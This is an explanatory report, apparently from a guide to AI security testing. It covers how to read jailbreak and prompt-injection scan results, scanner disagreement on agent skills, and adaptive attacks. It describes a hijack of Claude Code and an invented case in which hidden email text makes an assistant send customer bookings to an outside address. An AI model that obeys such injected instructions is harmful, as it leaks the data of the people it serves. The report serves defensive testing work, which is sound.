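*Agentic Security* (2026) reports that two customers of an automated penetration-testing tool independently complained that repeated scans of unchanged code gave different numbers of findings. This is partly because small chances of variation add up over a scan. If a scan involves L random decisions and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way again, the probability that two scans match at every step is at most κ^L. For 300 decisions and κ = 0.99, this limit is about 5%. The results will match more often than the routes do, because two scans can take different routes to the same finding.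 But a multi-turn scan, in which an attacker model makes choices at every turn, is harder to repeat than a list of prepared prompts because it involves more random decisions.

None of these code-scanning tools reports an attack success rate, and their figures don't transfer directly to a chatbot scan. But the figures suggest a team should worry about the list of findings as well as the score, since two scans can give similar totals but flag different faults.

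### A before-and-after comparison

The engineer at the travel company wants to know whether a repair worked. In the invented scan of 200 attempts, 20 attacks succeeded, but her rule-based evaluator marked 46 as successful and her LLM evaluator marked 24. If she repairs every fault, the true success rate drops from 10% to zero. If she then sends 200 prompts again and the evaluators' false positive rates stay the same, the rule-based evaluator will still mark about 36 attempts as successful and the LLM evaluator about seven.

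An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between two independent scans is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of attempts.

| | ASR before | ASR after | Drop in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based evaluator | 23% | 18% | 5 | −2.9 to 12.9 |
| LLM evaluator | 12% | 3.5% | 8.5 | 3.3 to 13.7 |

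The interval includes zero with the rule-based evaluator, so even a perfect repair can't be distinguished from chance, but the improvement is clear with the LLM evaluator. If an evaluator's error rates stay the same, the expected change in the score is the change in the true rate multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which is about 0.52 for the rule-based evaluator and 0.87 for the LLM evaluator. False positives that appear in both scans cancel out, but a poor evaluator still shrinks the measured improvement and adds noise. With the rule-based evaluator, the company would need roughly 460 attempts per scan for the expected drop to exceed the margin of error.

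The formula also assumes that the 200 attempts are independent. If they were 40 goals in five wordings each, an attempt would be more likely to succeed when another wording of the same goal had succeeded. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same goal, the variance would be three times as large (1 + 4 × 0.5). The interval for the LLM evaluator would then run from about −0.5 to 17.5 points, so even that result would no longer be clear because the interval would include zero.

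Scores for single categories are even less reliable, because a scanner may divide 200 attempts among 20 categories. *Understanding results*, part of the documentation for a small open-source scanner, gives an example in which three attacks all failed, producing a perfect score of 100 with a 90% interval from 52.6 to 100.

The engineer also has to decide whether her score should describe only the prompts she sent or similar prompts as well. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions that the benchmark might have included. The second estimate needs wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Sending the same 200 prompts after the repair is the best way to check whether the chatbot now resists them. But a filter that blocked only their exact wording would also pass this test, so she should add new prompts with the same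 goals and report those results separately.

### What a repeatable scan report must record

A colleague who reads the engineer's report in six months should be able to run the same scan again, or at least work out why the score has changed. For that, the report needs:

- the model's exact version and the date of the scan, along with the system prompt, filters, tools, permissions and any agent harness
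- the target's temperature, its maximum response length and the random seed, if the supplier lets customers set one
- the scanner's version and its full configuration file
- the text of every attack prompt, including any that a model wrote during the scan, and that attacker model's version and settings
- the number of attempts per goal, and whether the scanner stopped after the first success
- the written definition of a successful attack, and the policy it comes from
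- the evaluator's version, instructions and temperature, with its recall and false positive rate on hand-labelled responses from this target
- whether the ASR counts attempts, prompts or goals, and how it treats errors
- the ASR for the same prompts without any attack
- the number of successes and attempts in each category, with confidence intervals, and the range of scores if the team ran the scan more than once
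- every response with its label

Recording much of this takes no extra work. garak already logs the model's parameters, the prompts, the responses and the evaluators' labels for each run. Its overall score comes with a checksum, a short code that helps users tell whether two runs are comparable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes a version number for each test in the institute's public collection. The number changes whenever a new prompt, dataset, time limit or scoring rule could affect the results. For guardrail comparisons, Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* goes further by treating two scores as comparable only if their recorded test conditions are equal, a rule that software enforces.

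How many times to repeat a scan depends on its purpose. Praxen's developers suggest one run to understand an agent and about three to grade it, reporting the median and range. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at a temperature of zero, three at a low temperature and more at higher ones. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) repeats each attack against a randomly seeded target to estimate that attack's probability of success. The travel company could do this for its most serious findings. An attack that triggers a false refund in nine out of ten attempts is easy to retest after a repair, but one that works once in 50 could fail in a retest by chance, even if the flaw remains.

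The stored responses are the most valuable part of the record. If the supplier retires the model, nobody can repeat the scan, but the engineer can still run a better evaluator over the old responses and compare the result with a new scan, using the same evaluator for both. Chouldechova and colleagues could not do this with other researchers' published results because the logs lacked enough detail, so they had to rerun the experiments.

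## Whether different scanners agree, and how many planted faults they find

An engineer who doubts one scanner's result can run another to check it. Prompt-based scanners are hard to compare this way because each sends its own attack prompts and judges the replies differently. Scanners that read agent skills are easier to compare because several can examine the same files.

### Four tools on the same model

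Brokman and colleagues sent each scanner's jailbreak prompts to the same four models. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) according to each scanner's own evaluator.

| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
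| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

The attack success rate (ASR) on Command R ranges from 8% to 73%, but the four scanners sent largely different prompts. Under the label "jailbreak", garak sent DAN prompts, encoded requests and questions from a public dataset called Do Not Answer. CyberSecEval sent prompt injections. Giskard combined prompt injections with control characters, which can disrupt a model's output without asking for anything harmful. Command R could resist one of these groups of prompts and fail against another, so all four figures could be accurate.

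PyRIT's figure of 8% also depends partly on the researchers' skill. Some of its attacks, like some of Giskard's, came as instructions for building an attack, not finished prompts, so Brokman and colleagues built them. Someone with more practice at attacking models might have done better with the same tool.

Evaluator mistakes account for some of the spread. The margin of error on garak's attack success rate was about 17 percentage points, so the true rate could be as low as 56%, which is close to the results from Giskard and CyberSecEval but still far above PyRIT's 8%.

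The tools agree somewhat better about which models are weak. garak, Giskard and CyberSecEval all had their highest success rate on Command R, and garak, PyRIT and CyberSecEval all had their lowest on Llama 3 8B. Giskard's lowest was on GPT-4o, but only narrowly, with seven of its 90 prompts working there and nine on Llama. The evidence for this agreement is weak, because CyberSecEval's four scores are within six points of each other and three of PyRIT's are within two. Still, a team choosing between two models might find that several scanners rank them the same way, even when the scanners' percentages differ widely.

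None of these figures shows how many of Command R's weaknesses a tool found. An ASR of 73% means that garak's evaluator counted 73% of the prompts as successful. Measuring recall would require a list of all the model's faults, which nobody has. Brokman and colleagues call garak's attacks the highest in quality because of their success rates, but garak's own evaluator produced those rates, so a lenient evaluator could also explain them.

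### What each prompt-based tool covers

To compare coverage, Brokman and colleagues sorted about 35 types of attack into five categories. These are the numbers of prompts they ran in each:

| Attack category | garak | PyRIT | Giskard | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 802 | 310 | 90 | 251 |
| Context and continuation (leading the model into biased, false or otherwise unwanted text) | 2,852 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
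| Harmful or insecure code | 252 | 0 | 0 | 757 |
| Gradient-based (text computed from a model's internals) | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-turn conversations | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Jailbreaks are the only category that all four tools cover. Even where two tools share a category, they may test for different faults. On Command R, garak's code prompts had an attack success rate of 74%, compared with 10% for CyberSecEval's. garak's prompts were requests for malware, while many of CyberSecEval's were ordinary programming tasks.

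More prompts don't necessarily mean better coverage for a particular company. garak sent about 20 times as many prompts as Giskard, but only Giskard had a category called information disclosure in the versions tested, the closest match to a chatbot that reveals strangers' bookings. If the travel company had switched from Giskard to garak for the larger library, it might have lost the test it needed most. All four tools have changed since 2024, so the table is a poor guide to what they contain now, but the same thing could happen with current versions.

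The mix of prompts also affects any overall score. Almost three quarters of garak's prompts fell in the context and continuation category. Its overall score for Command R comes to about 37% if every prompt counts equally and 55% if every category does.

Some prompts appear in more than one tool. garak and Giskard both include DAN jailbreaks, and Giskard's come from a fixed set of only 35 prompts. If both tools report that a chatbot falls for DAN, they may have sent it the same text, in which case the second report adds little to the first. Brokman and colleagues list the types of attack in each tool but do not count the prompts that the tools share. An engineer can check her own scans by searching the stored prompts for duplicates. Duplicates are likely where two tools draw on the same public collections, and those tools will also tend to miss the same unpublished attacks.

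### Five scanners on the same 27,111 skills

*Context Matters* compares five scanners on skills listed by Skills.sh, a marketplace that links to skills stored on GitHub. Agent Trust Hub, Snyk and Socket supply the marketplace's own security reports. The other two are the Cisco Skill Scanner and a classifier that the researchers built on GPT-5.3. All five produced verdicts for 27,111 of the skills.

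| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share of all 27,111 | Share of the 8,402 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,709 | 69.0% | |
| One | 6,032 | 22.2% | 71.8% |
| Two | 1,629 | 6.0% | 19.4% |
| Three | 540 | 2.0% | 6.4% |
| Four | 168 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| All five | 33 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

All five scanners flagged the same 33 skills, which make up 0.12% of all the skills and 0.39% of those that any tool flagged. The scanners gave the same verdict on 69% of the skills, almost always by passing them. That agreement isn't very informative, because tools that seldom flag anything will agree on most skills whether or not the tools are any good.

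All five scanners agree more often than chance would predict. Together they raised 11,747 flags. If each had flagged skills at random, the expected number of skills flagged by all five would be less than one, however the flags were divided among the tools. The scanners therefore respond to some of the same things, even though all five rarely flag the same skill.

The tools also flag very different numbers of skills. Of all the skills they scanned on Skills.sh, Socket flagged 3.8%, Snyk 7.7%, Agent Trust Hub 13.8%, Cisco 14.0% and the GPT-5.3 classifier 27.3%. All five can flag the same skill only if Socket flags it, so Socket's low rate limits how many flagged skills they can agree on. The classifier flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco flagged, and Cisco flagged 10% of the skills that the classifier flagged, because the same overlap is divided by a different total in each case.

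Counting flags by repository, the project folder that stores skills, makes the marketplace look much worse than counting by skill, but it doesn't mean that more skills are harmful. In a larger set of 62,219 skills, 19% were flagged by at least one tool, though this count seems to cover only the marketplace's three scanners. Because one repository can hold many skills, 46% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Among repositories whose skills had more than 1,000 installations, the figure was 61%.

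### Three scanners on ClawHub

In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc and colleagues compared three kinds of scanner on 67,453 skill versions from ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines over a skill's files and checks the reputation of its web addresses. A static analyser looks for dangerous patterns in code and text. NVIDIA's SkillSpector relies partly on a language model to assess what a skill's instructions would let an agent do.

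At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, or 53%. Of those, 29,153 (81.9%) were flagged by exactly one scanner and 468 by all three. The three scanners raised 42,515 flags in total, and about 69% of these were on skills that no other scanner flagged.

SkillSpector raised 26,527 of the uncorroborated flags, or 91%, because it flagged almost half of the registry while each of the other two tools flagged less than 8%. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects how readily SkillSpector flags skills. VirusTotal and the static analyser also rarely agreed with each other. At least one of them flagged 9,073 skills, but both flagged only 586 of these, or 6.5%.

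Koc and colleagues also calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of skills on which two scanners gave the same verdict, and pₑ is the share expected if each had kept its own flagging rate but chosen skills at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. VirusTotal and the static analyser gave the same verdict on 87.4% of the skills, which sounds excellent. But both passed the great majority of skills, so chance alone would give 86.7%:

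κ = (0.874 − 0.867) / (1 − 0.867) ≈ 0.05

The highest kappa for any pair was 0.08, between the static analyser and SkillSpector.

Even the same scanner can flag very different shares of the same registry. *Context Matters* reports that VirusTotal flagged 36% of 12,213 ClawHub skills. Koc and colleagues found that it had flagged 8% of the 65,640 skills with a result in a snapshot from May 31, 2026. The registry grew nearly fourfold between March and May, and the two studies may also have counted different verdicts as failures. A percentage of "malicious" skills is therefore hard to interpret without the date of the data and the definition of "malicious".

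### Noise or different faults

The low overlap has two plausible explanations. The scanners may flag many skills that have nothing wrong with them, with each tool making different mistakes. Or they may find real faults of different kinds.

The scanners tend to flag different faults. Koc and colleagues compared their flags with ClawHub's final verdict on each skill. Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. Of the 25,504 with a suspicious verdict, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. This fits what the tools examine. Known malware is usually in a skill's bundled files, which antivirus engines scan, while an instruction that gives an agent too much authority is in the text that SkillSpector examines.

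However, the comparison is not fully independent, because a language model, usually GPT-5.5, produced the final verdicts with the three scanners' results as input. If the model gives heavy weight to antivirus alerts when judging a skill, VirusTotal will match most malicious verdicts whether or not they are correct. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts are not ground truth. Several of them work at NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, and the others work at the foundation behind OpenClaw, so both organisations have some interest in a finding that the scanners complement each other.

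SkillSpector also flagged a third of the skills that ClawHub judged clean. One of these copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using a login token already on the computer. SkillSpector gave it the top risk score of 100. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, because the skill openly does something risky that its users want. They read a SkillSpector flag as a description of the risk a user would be accepting, not an accusation against the skill's author.

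The best evidence that scanners raise many false alarms comes from a follow-up analysis in *Context Matters*. The researchers took a sample of skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 classifier had flagged as serious risks, and compared them with the surrounding GitHub projects. Of 2,887 cases, each one skill in one repository, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. For example, a skill that reads a password may seem alarming alone but reasonable inside a project for managing that account.

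That 0.52% is a share of flagged cases, not of all skills, and it probably underestimates how many were harmful. A language model made the comparison from a few hundred lines of each project. It counted a case as suspicious only when the skill matched a repository that itself looked suspicious, so it would miss a harmful skill in an unrelated or respectable project. Another warning sign, an immature repository only weakly connected to the skill, appeared in 121 cases. Two reviewers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged all of them benign, but the sample is so small that the true share of harmful ones could still be as high as about 15%.

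Even at 15%, most of the flags would be false alarms, although two scanners had agreed on them. Noise therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement about whether a skill is malicious. There is a stronger case that the scanners are finding different faults when they assess what damage a skill could do, since excessive permissions are a real weakness even in a benign skill. The travel company would want both answers before giving a skill to an agent that can issue refunds, but it should not add them together.

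### Tests with known answers

Marketplace studies cannot show which flags are right, because that requires skills already labelled malicious or benign. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, combined 11 public collections into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They removed duplicates and 34 skills with conflicting labels. Some of the malicious skills came from real marketplaces, but researchers made many by adding an attack to an ordinary skill.

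They tested three scanners on the whole set and then on 839 malicious and 545 benign skills from three held-out collections. The held-out skills matter mainly for detectors that learn from examples, since they show how well a detector works on skills from unfamiliar sources. *The Devil Wears Markdown* describes a smaller test with 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.

| Test | Scanner and rule for flagging | Malicious skills flagged (recall) | Benign skills flagged (false positive rate) |
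|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, held-out sources | Cisco, high or critical alert | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, held-out sources | SkillSpector without its LLM, blocking verdict | 0% | 0.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, held-out sources | SkillFortify, medium alert or above | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, full set | Cisco, high or critical alert | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, full set | Cisco, medium alert or above | 12.7% | 2.5% |
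| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco, any alert | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco with a small LLM, its own verdict | 85% | 67% |

No scanner in the table combines high recall with few false alarms. SkillFortify did worse than random flagging on the held-out sources, because it flagged benign skills about twice as often as malicious ones. SkillSpector's results varied widely with its settings. It flagged almost half of all skills on ClawHub, but it flagged none of the 839 malicious ones when run without its language model and with a stricter rule. The second result doesn't establish how the complete tool would have done.

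In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Cisco's scanner missed more malicious skills and raised more false alarms with a language model than without one. The model, Qwen3:8B, is small enough to run on an ordinary workstation, so a stronger one might do better.

Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that weighs only the words in a skill's instructions. When the training and test skills came from the same collections, it caught 96% of the malicious skills and flagged 9% of the benign ones. On the held-out collections, it still caught 96% of the malicious skills but flagged 62% of the benign ones. It had apparently learned what benign skills looked like in certain collections and flagged unfamiliar ones. Any scanner tuned on one collection could similarly flag benign skills that a customer wants to install.

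Scanners do worst when the harmful part is somewhere they do not check. *MMSkillRisk* reports a test with altered images in which each of five scanners flagged just as many of the 28 clean skills as of the 36 compromised ones, between one and four in each group.

### Why Cisco's recall was 2.5% in one test and 91% in another

Both figures come from Cisco's scanner run without its language model. The two tests differed in what the scanner could read, which alerts counted and which skills it examined.

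Wang and colleagues gave every scanner only SKILL.md, the file with a skill's written instructions. Cisco's scanner also inspects scripts and compiled code, but those files were missing, so it could not detect an attack that was entirely in a script. *The Devil Wears Markdown* describes a test on complete skills. Wang and colleagues also ran Cisco's scanner with an older version of one component than it requires, which may have slightly reduced the number of detections.

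Wang and colleagues used a much stricter rule for counting a flag than *The Devil Wears Markdown* did. They required a high or critical alert, while *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted a single alert of any severity, a threshold chosen using a separate set of 560 skills. At that threshold the scanner flagged more than half of the benign skills too. The median number of alerts was one for both malicious and benign skills, so the two groups would be hard to separate at any threshold.

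A lower threshold cannot explain the whole difference, though. If a scanner flagged skills at random, its recall would equal its false positive rate, so the gap between the two roughly measures how well it tells malicious skills from benign ones. The gap was 1.4 percentage points on the held-out sources, 5.6 on the full set and 10.2 on the full set with medium alerts included. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* it was 36. Cisco's scanner separated malicious from benign skills better there, either because it could read all the files or because the malicious skills were easier to recognise.

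The samples certainly differed. Of the 839 held-out malicious skills, 728 came from one collection, SkillHarm, which consists of attacks added to existing skills. Half of the malicious skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown* came from a collection that the security company Datadog maintains. The other half came from an older collection, MalSkillBench. Wang and colleagues, whose own collection has a similar name, also drew heavily on MalSkillBench.

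That shared source allows a rough comparison. MalSkillBench supplied about 3,430 of the 7,505 malicious skills in the full set. Counting only high and critical alerts, Cisco flagged about 480 malicious skills. Even if all of them came from MalSkillBench, Cisco's recall on that collection was at most 14%, or 28% with medium alerts included. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Cisco missed seven of the 80 malicious skills. If about half of the 80 came from MalSkillBench, as in the researchers' whole corpus, Cisco caught at least 33 of those 40, or more than 80%.

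The settings therefore probably matter more than the samples. The travel company should not expect 91% recall from a scan that reports only serious alerts or reads only the instructions. It could get closer by scanning the complete skill and investigating every alert, but it would then also have to examine more than half of the harmless skills.

### Test sets built by a tool's own maker

One of the three held-out collections in the study by Wang and colleagues, SkillFortifyBench, came from the developer of SkillFortify and contained 90 malicious and 90 benign skills. Excluding this collection lowered SkillFortify's recall on the held-out skills from 25.3% to 16.7% and raised its false positive rate from 49.9% to 59.8%.

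Those percentages imply that SkillFortify flagged 87 of the 90 malicious skills and none of the 90 benign ones in its own developer's collection, but 125 of 749 malicious skills and 272 of 455 benign ones in the other two collections. Such a gap can arise without cheating, because someone who writes both the rules and the examples will naturally think of the same attacks for each, and the examples may then have little in common with what other people write.

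The same concern applies to SkillTrustBench, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Zhuque Lab also makes AI-Infra-Guard and uses SkillTrustBench to evaluate it. The benchmark's 5,520 human-labelled skills include 2,863 malicious and 1,643 normal ones. Most of the others are suspicious or vulnerable skills without clear evidence of malice. SkillTrustBench also supplied almost three quarters of the benign skills in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, so a false positive rate from their full set mostly reflects what Tencent considers a normal skill.

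Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-Infra-Guard* that the tool's false positive rate on SkillTrustBench ranges from 1.20% to 18.67%, depending on which language model judges the skills. Switching models can therefore change the number of false alarms more than fifteenfold. These figures cover only the tool's skill check.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* also compares existing scanners with the researchers' own system, which runs each skill in an isolated sandbox and uses language models to assess the evidence. It caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged only five of the 60 benign ones. The comparison favours this system, because the researchers developed it on skills from the same collections as the test and it used far larger models than the Cisco configuration did. A more informative test measured what the sandbox evidence added. From a skill's contents alone, the language models caught 54 malicious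 skills and flagged 21 benign ones. Adding the sandbox evidence raised detections to 63 and cut false alarms to five. Watching what a skill does seems to help considerably, though the researchers ran each skill only once and did not check whether the results would repeat.

### How many flags are correct

A false positive rate can seem reassuringly low because it doesn't reflect how rare malicious skills are. Suppose the travel company uses AI-Infra-Guard to screen 1,000 skills, 10 of which are malicious. Zorz gives no recall figure, so assume the tool catches 90% of malicious skills whichever language model it uses.

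Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 skills, 10 of them malicious, and flags nine of those 10. With a language model that gives a false positive rate of 18.67%, it also flags about 185 of the 990 harmless skills, so only nine of its 194 flags, or about 5%, are correct. With a model that gives a rate of 1.20%, it flags about 12 harmless skills, so nine of its 21 flags, or about 43%, are correct. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to examine each flagged skill, she spends about 48 hours with the first model and about five with the second.

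The general formula for precision, the share of flags that are correct, is:

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, the share of skills that are malicious. The tool flags 18.67% of harmless skills, and in this example 95% of its flags are wrong. Zorz mistakes the first figure for the second, writing that at the high end "close to one flag in five" wastes somebody's time.

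The mistake is easy to make because test sets contain so many malicious skills. With the same assumed recall, and leaving aside the suspicious and vulnerable skills, about 89% of the flags on SkillTrustBench would be correct even at the higher false positive rate. A marketplace has many more harmless skills for each malicious one, so the same error rates would make a larger share of the flags wrong.

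Nobody knows the real base rate, and estimates differ widely. ClawHub's automated review rated about three in 1,000 skills malicious. Koc and colleagues also cite an audit by the security company Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on the same registry, or about 120 in 1,000. The table shows the share of correct flags for those rates and for the example, still assuming 90% recall.

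| Malicious skills per 1,000 | False positive rate 18.67% | False positive rate 1.20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 18% |
| 10 | 5% | 43% |
| 120 | 40% | 91% |

The language model with the fewest false alarms isn't necessarily the best choice, because it may also miss more malicious skills. If the model behind the 1.20% figure caught only 30% of them, it would find three of the 10, and about 20% of its flags would be correct. The company would have a short list to review but would approve the other seven malicious skills for use. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Cisco's scanner had a 1.1% false positive rate but an even lower detection rate than in this example.

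Examining only the skills that two scanners both flag can reduce the work, but it helps less when the scanners make mistakes on the same skills. If each had 90% recall and an 18.67% false positive rate, and their mistakes were independent, both would flag about eight of the 10 malicious skills and 35 of the harmless ones, raising the share of correct flags from 5% to 19%. But scanners' mistakes often overlap, since a harmless skill that handles passwords or downloads software can look dangerous to several tools. In the repository check that *Context Matters* describes, Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 classifier had both flagged every skill, and nearly all of them appeared harmless in context.

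## What a clean scan says about resistance to real attackers

Suppose the travel company's engineer sends 300 attack prompts to the chatbot, every attack fails, and her evaluator makes no mistakes. No scan of that size could give a better result. If each attempt independently had the same probability p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

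(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/300 ≈ 3/300 = 1%

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n failures and no successes is about 3/n. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but the scan can't rule out 1%.

At a rate of 1%, an attacker with 1,000 tries would succeed ten times on average and would have about a one in 23,000 chance of failing every time. To be 95% confident that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance of ever succeeding, the company would need about 58,000 clean attempts, or 58 for every attempt the attacker makes. An imperfect evaluator raises the upper limit on the true success rate. If hers detected only 70% of real successes, 300 clean results would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

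All these figures are valid only if attackers draw their prompts from the same pool as the scanner. Real attackers don't, and a larger scan doesn't correct for that.

### A clean result and what followed

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at Anthropic's request. Willison quotes Anthropic's announcement that none of 720 indirect prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. In this mode, the agent acts without asking the user each time, and a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 0.4%. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. If repeats of a scenario always ended the same way, there were only 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 4%.

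In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's program while using Opus 5, one of the three models, in auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he tried three variants five times each, with success rates between 60% and 80%. With so few attempts, three successes out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, but even 15% is well above 4%. Anthropic told him that the behaviour was as designed and, in his paraphrase, that auto mode is "not a security guarantee".

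The two results are compatible because Rehberger used a different kind of attack from the one Trajectory Labs tested. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction that Rehberger's attack was not strictly prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the attacker's website.

### Prompts that developers have already seen

Many scanners rely on published attack prompts, which model developers can read too. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit FAR.AI expect exact copies of public prompts to work less well because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. They therefore wrote a new version of each public jailbreak based on the same idea.

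A clean scan with public prompts may mean that the chatbot resists a whole type of attack, or only that its filter recognises certain sentences. An engineer can distinguish the two by rewriting a sample of the prompts. If the chatbot blocks all 300 originals but fails on 12 of 100 rewritten ones, the clean scan mostly measured whether the filter recognised the original wording. Keeping test prompts secret also helps. The security company Gray Swan does this for the benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to keep the prompts out of models' training data. A public scanner cannot keep its built-in prompts secret, but its users can add their own.

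### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported near-zero attack success rates, usually from tests with fixed prompts or weak automated attacks. The researchers instead used programs that propose an attack, observe the defended system's response, and revise the attack. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

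Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate was 2% for fixed attacks and 96% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks were somewhat less successful against PIGuard, a filter, at 71%.

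The human contestants broke all of the contest's scenarios, while fixed attacks broke none. On a selected subset, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A scenario counted as broken if any of several hundred people succeeded, so the human result doesn't show what one attacker could do in an afternoon.

Nasr and colleagues also gave their programs ample computing power and, for the filters, a confidence score that a customer using a chat window would never see. They were testing whether the defences could be broken at all, so their percentages are not forecasts of how often criminals will succeed. One of the researchers, Schulhoff, sells human red teaming.

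A later study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found a similar but smaller gap in tests of several of the same defences on one small model, Qwen3-4B. The defences that did best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The researchers were proposing a defence of their own, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in the others.

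Scanners can close part of this gap by running multi-turn attacks. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo tested GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, the jailbreak success rate rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios. An engineer who ran only the baseline test would have seen a fairly reassuring result.

Contests also show how often skilled people succeed against current models. In one that Gray Swan hosted, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents and succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre. The paper behind the post, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), gives success rates per attempt from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest,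 the range across 24 models was 0.3% to 11.4%.

If 0.3% of attack prompts succeed against a model, a scan of 300 prompts as good as the contestants' would come back clean about 41% of the time. If 11.4% succeed, it would almost never come back clean. A clean scan with strong prompts can therefore rule out that a model is among the weakest, but it can't show that a stronger model is safe.

CAISI reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way around. A scanner whose prompts come from attacks that worked on old, weak models may therefore be a very easy test for a robust one.

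### A safe model in an unsafe application

Suppose the travel company gives its booking staff an email assistant that can read the inbox, look up bookings and send messages. The engineer connects her scanner directly to the underlying model and sends 300 jailbreak prompts. The model refuses them all.

A week later, a message arrives with an ordinary question about luggage. It also contains text, hidden from the staff, with an instruction to send recent bookings to an outside address. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, it reads the hidden instruction too, sends the bookings and then writes a good summary.

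The jailbreak scan could not have found this fault. It tested whether the model would produce forbidden content, but sending an email is part of the assistant's job. This email was harmful because of who gave the instruction, whose data it contained and where it went. The scan couldn't test any of this because the bare model had no inbox, bookings or way to send anything. Even a scan of the whole application might miss the fault if the evaluator read only the assistant's reply, which was a good summary.

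To test for it, the engineer needs a copy of the assistant with invented bookings, a mailbox where she can put hostile messages, and a record of every email the assistant sends. PyRIT can deliver the messages, and Promptfoo can scan a complete application, as NVISO's consultant did. She should also set the company's software to require an employee's approval before it sends customer data to a new address. That check works even when the model follows the hidden text.

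According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect ones. Its failure rate was therefore 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones. If an assistant with the higher failure rate read 100 hostile messages, and the outcomes were independent, at least one attack would succeed about 95% of the time.

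An application can also be safer than the model inside it. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, but only when a safeguard called auto mode was turned on. A company that put Opus 5 in its own software without auto mode could not rely on that result.

Realistic tasks may expose faults that simpler tests miss. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* places attacks inside long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and describes itself as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits from such a finding.

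### What it costs to break a model

An attacker may care less about how often attempts work than about the price of finding one attack that works reliably. FAR.AI estimates that price in its AI Security Leaderboard, which it launched in July 2026 with a proposed minimum standard for safeguards. The tests cover requests for help with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

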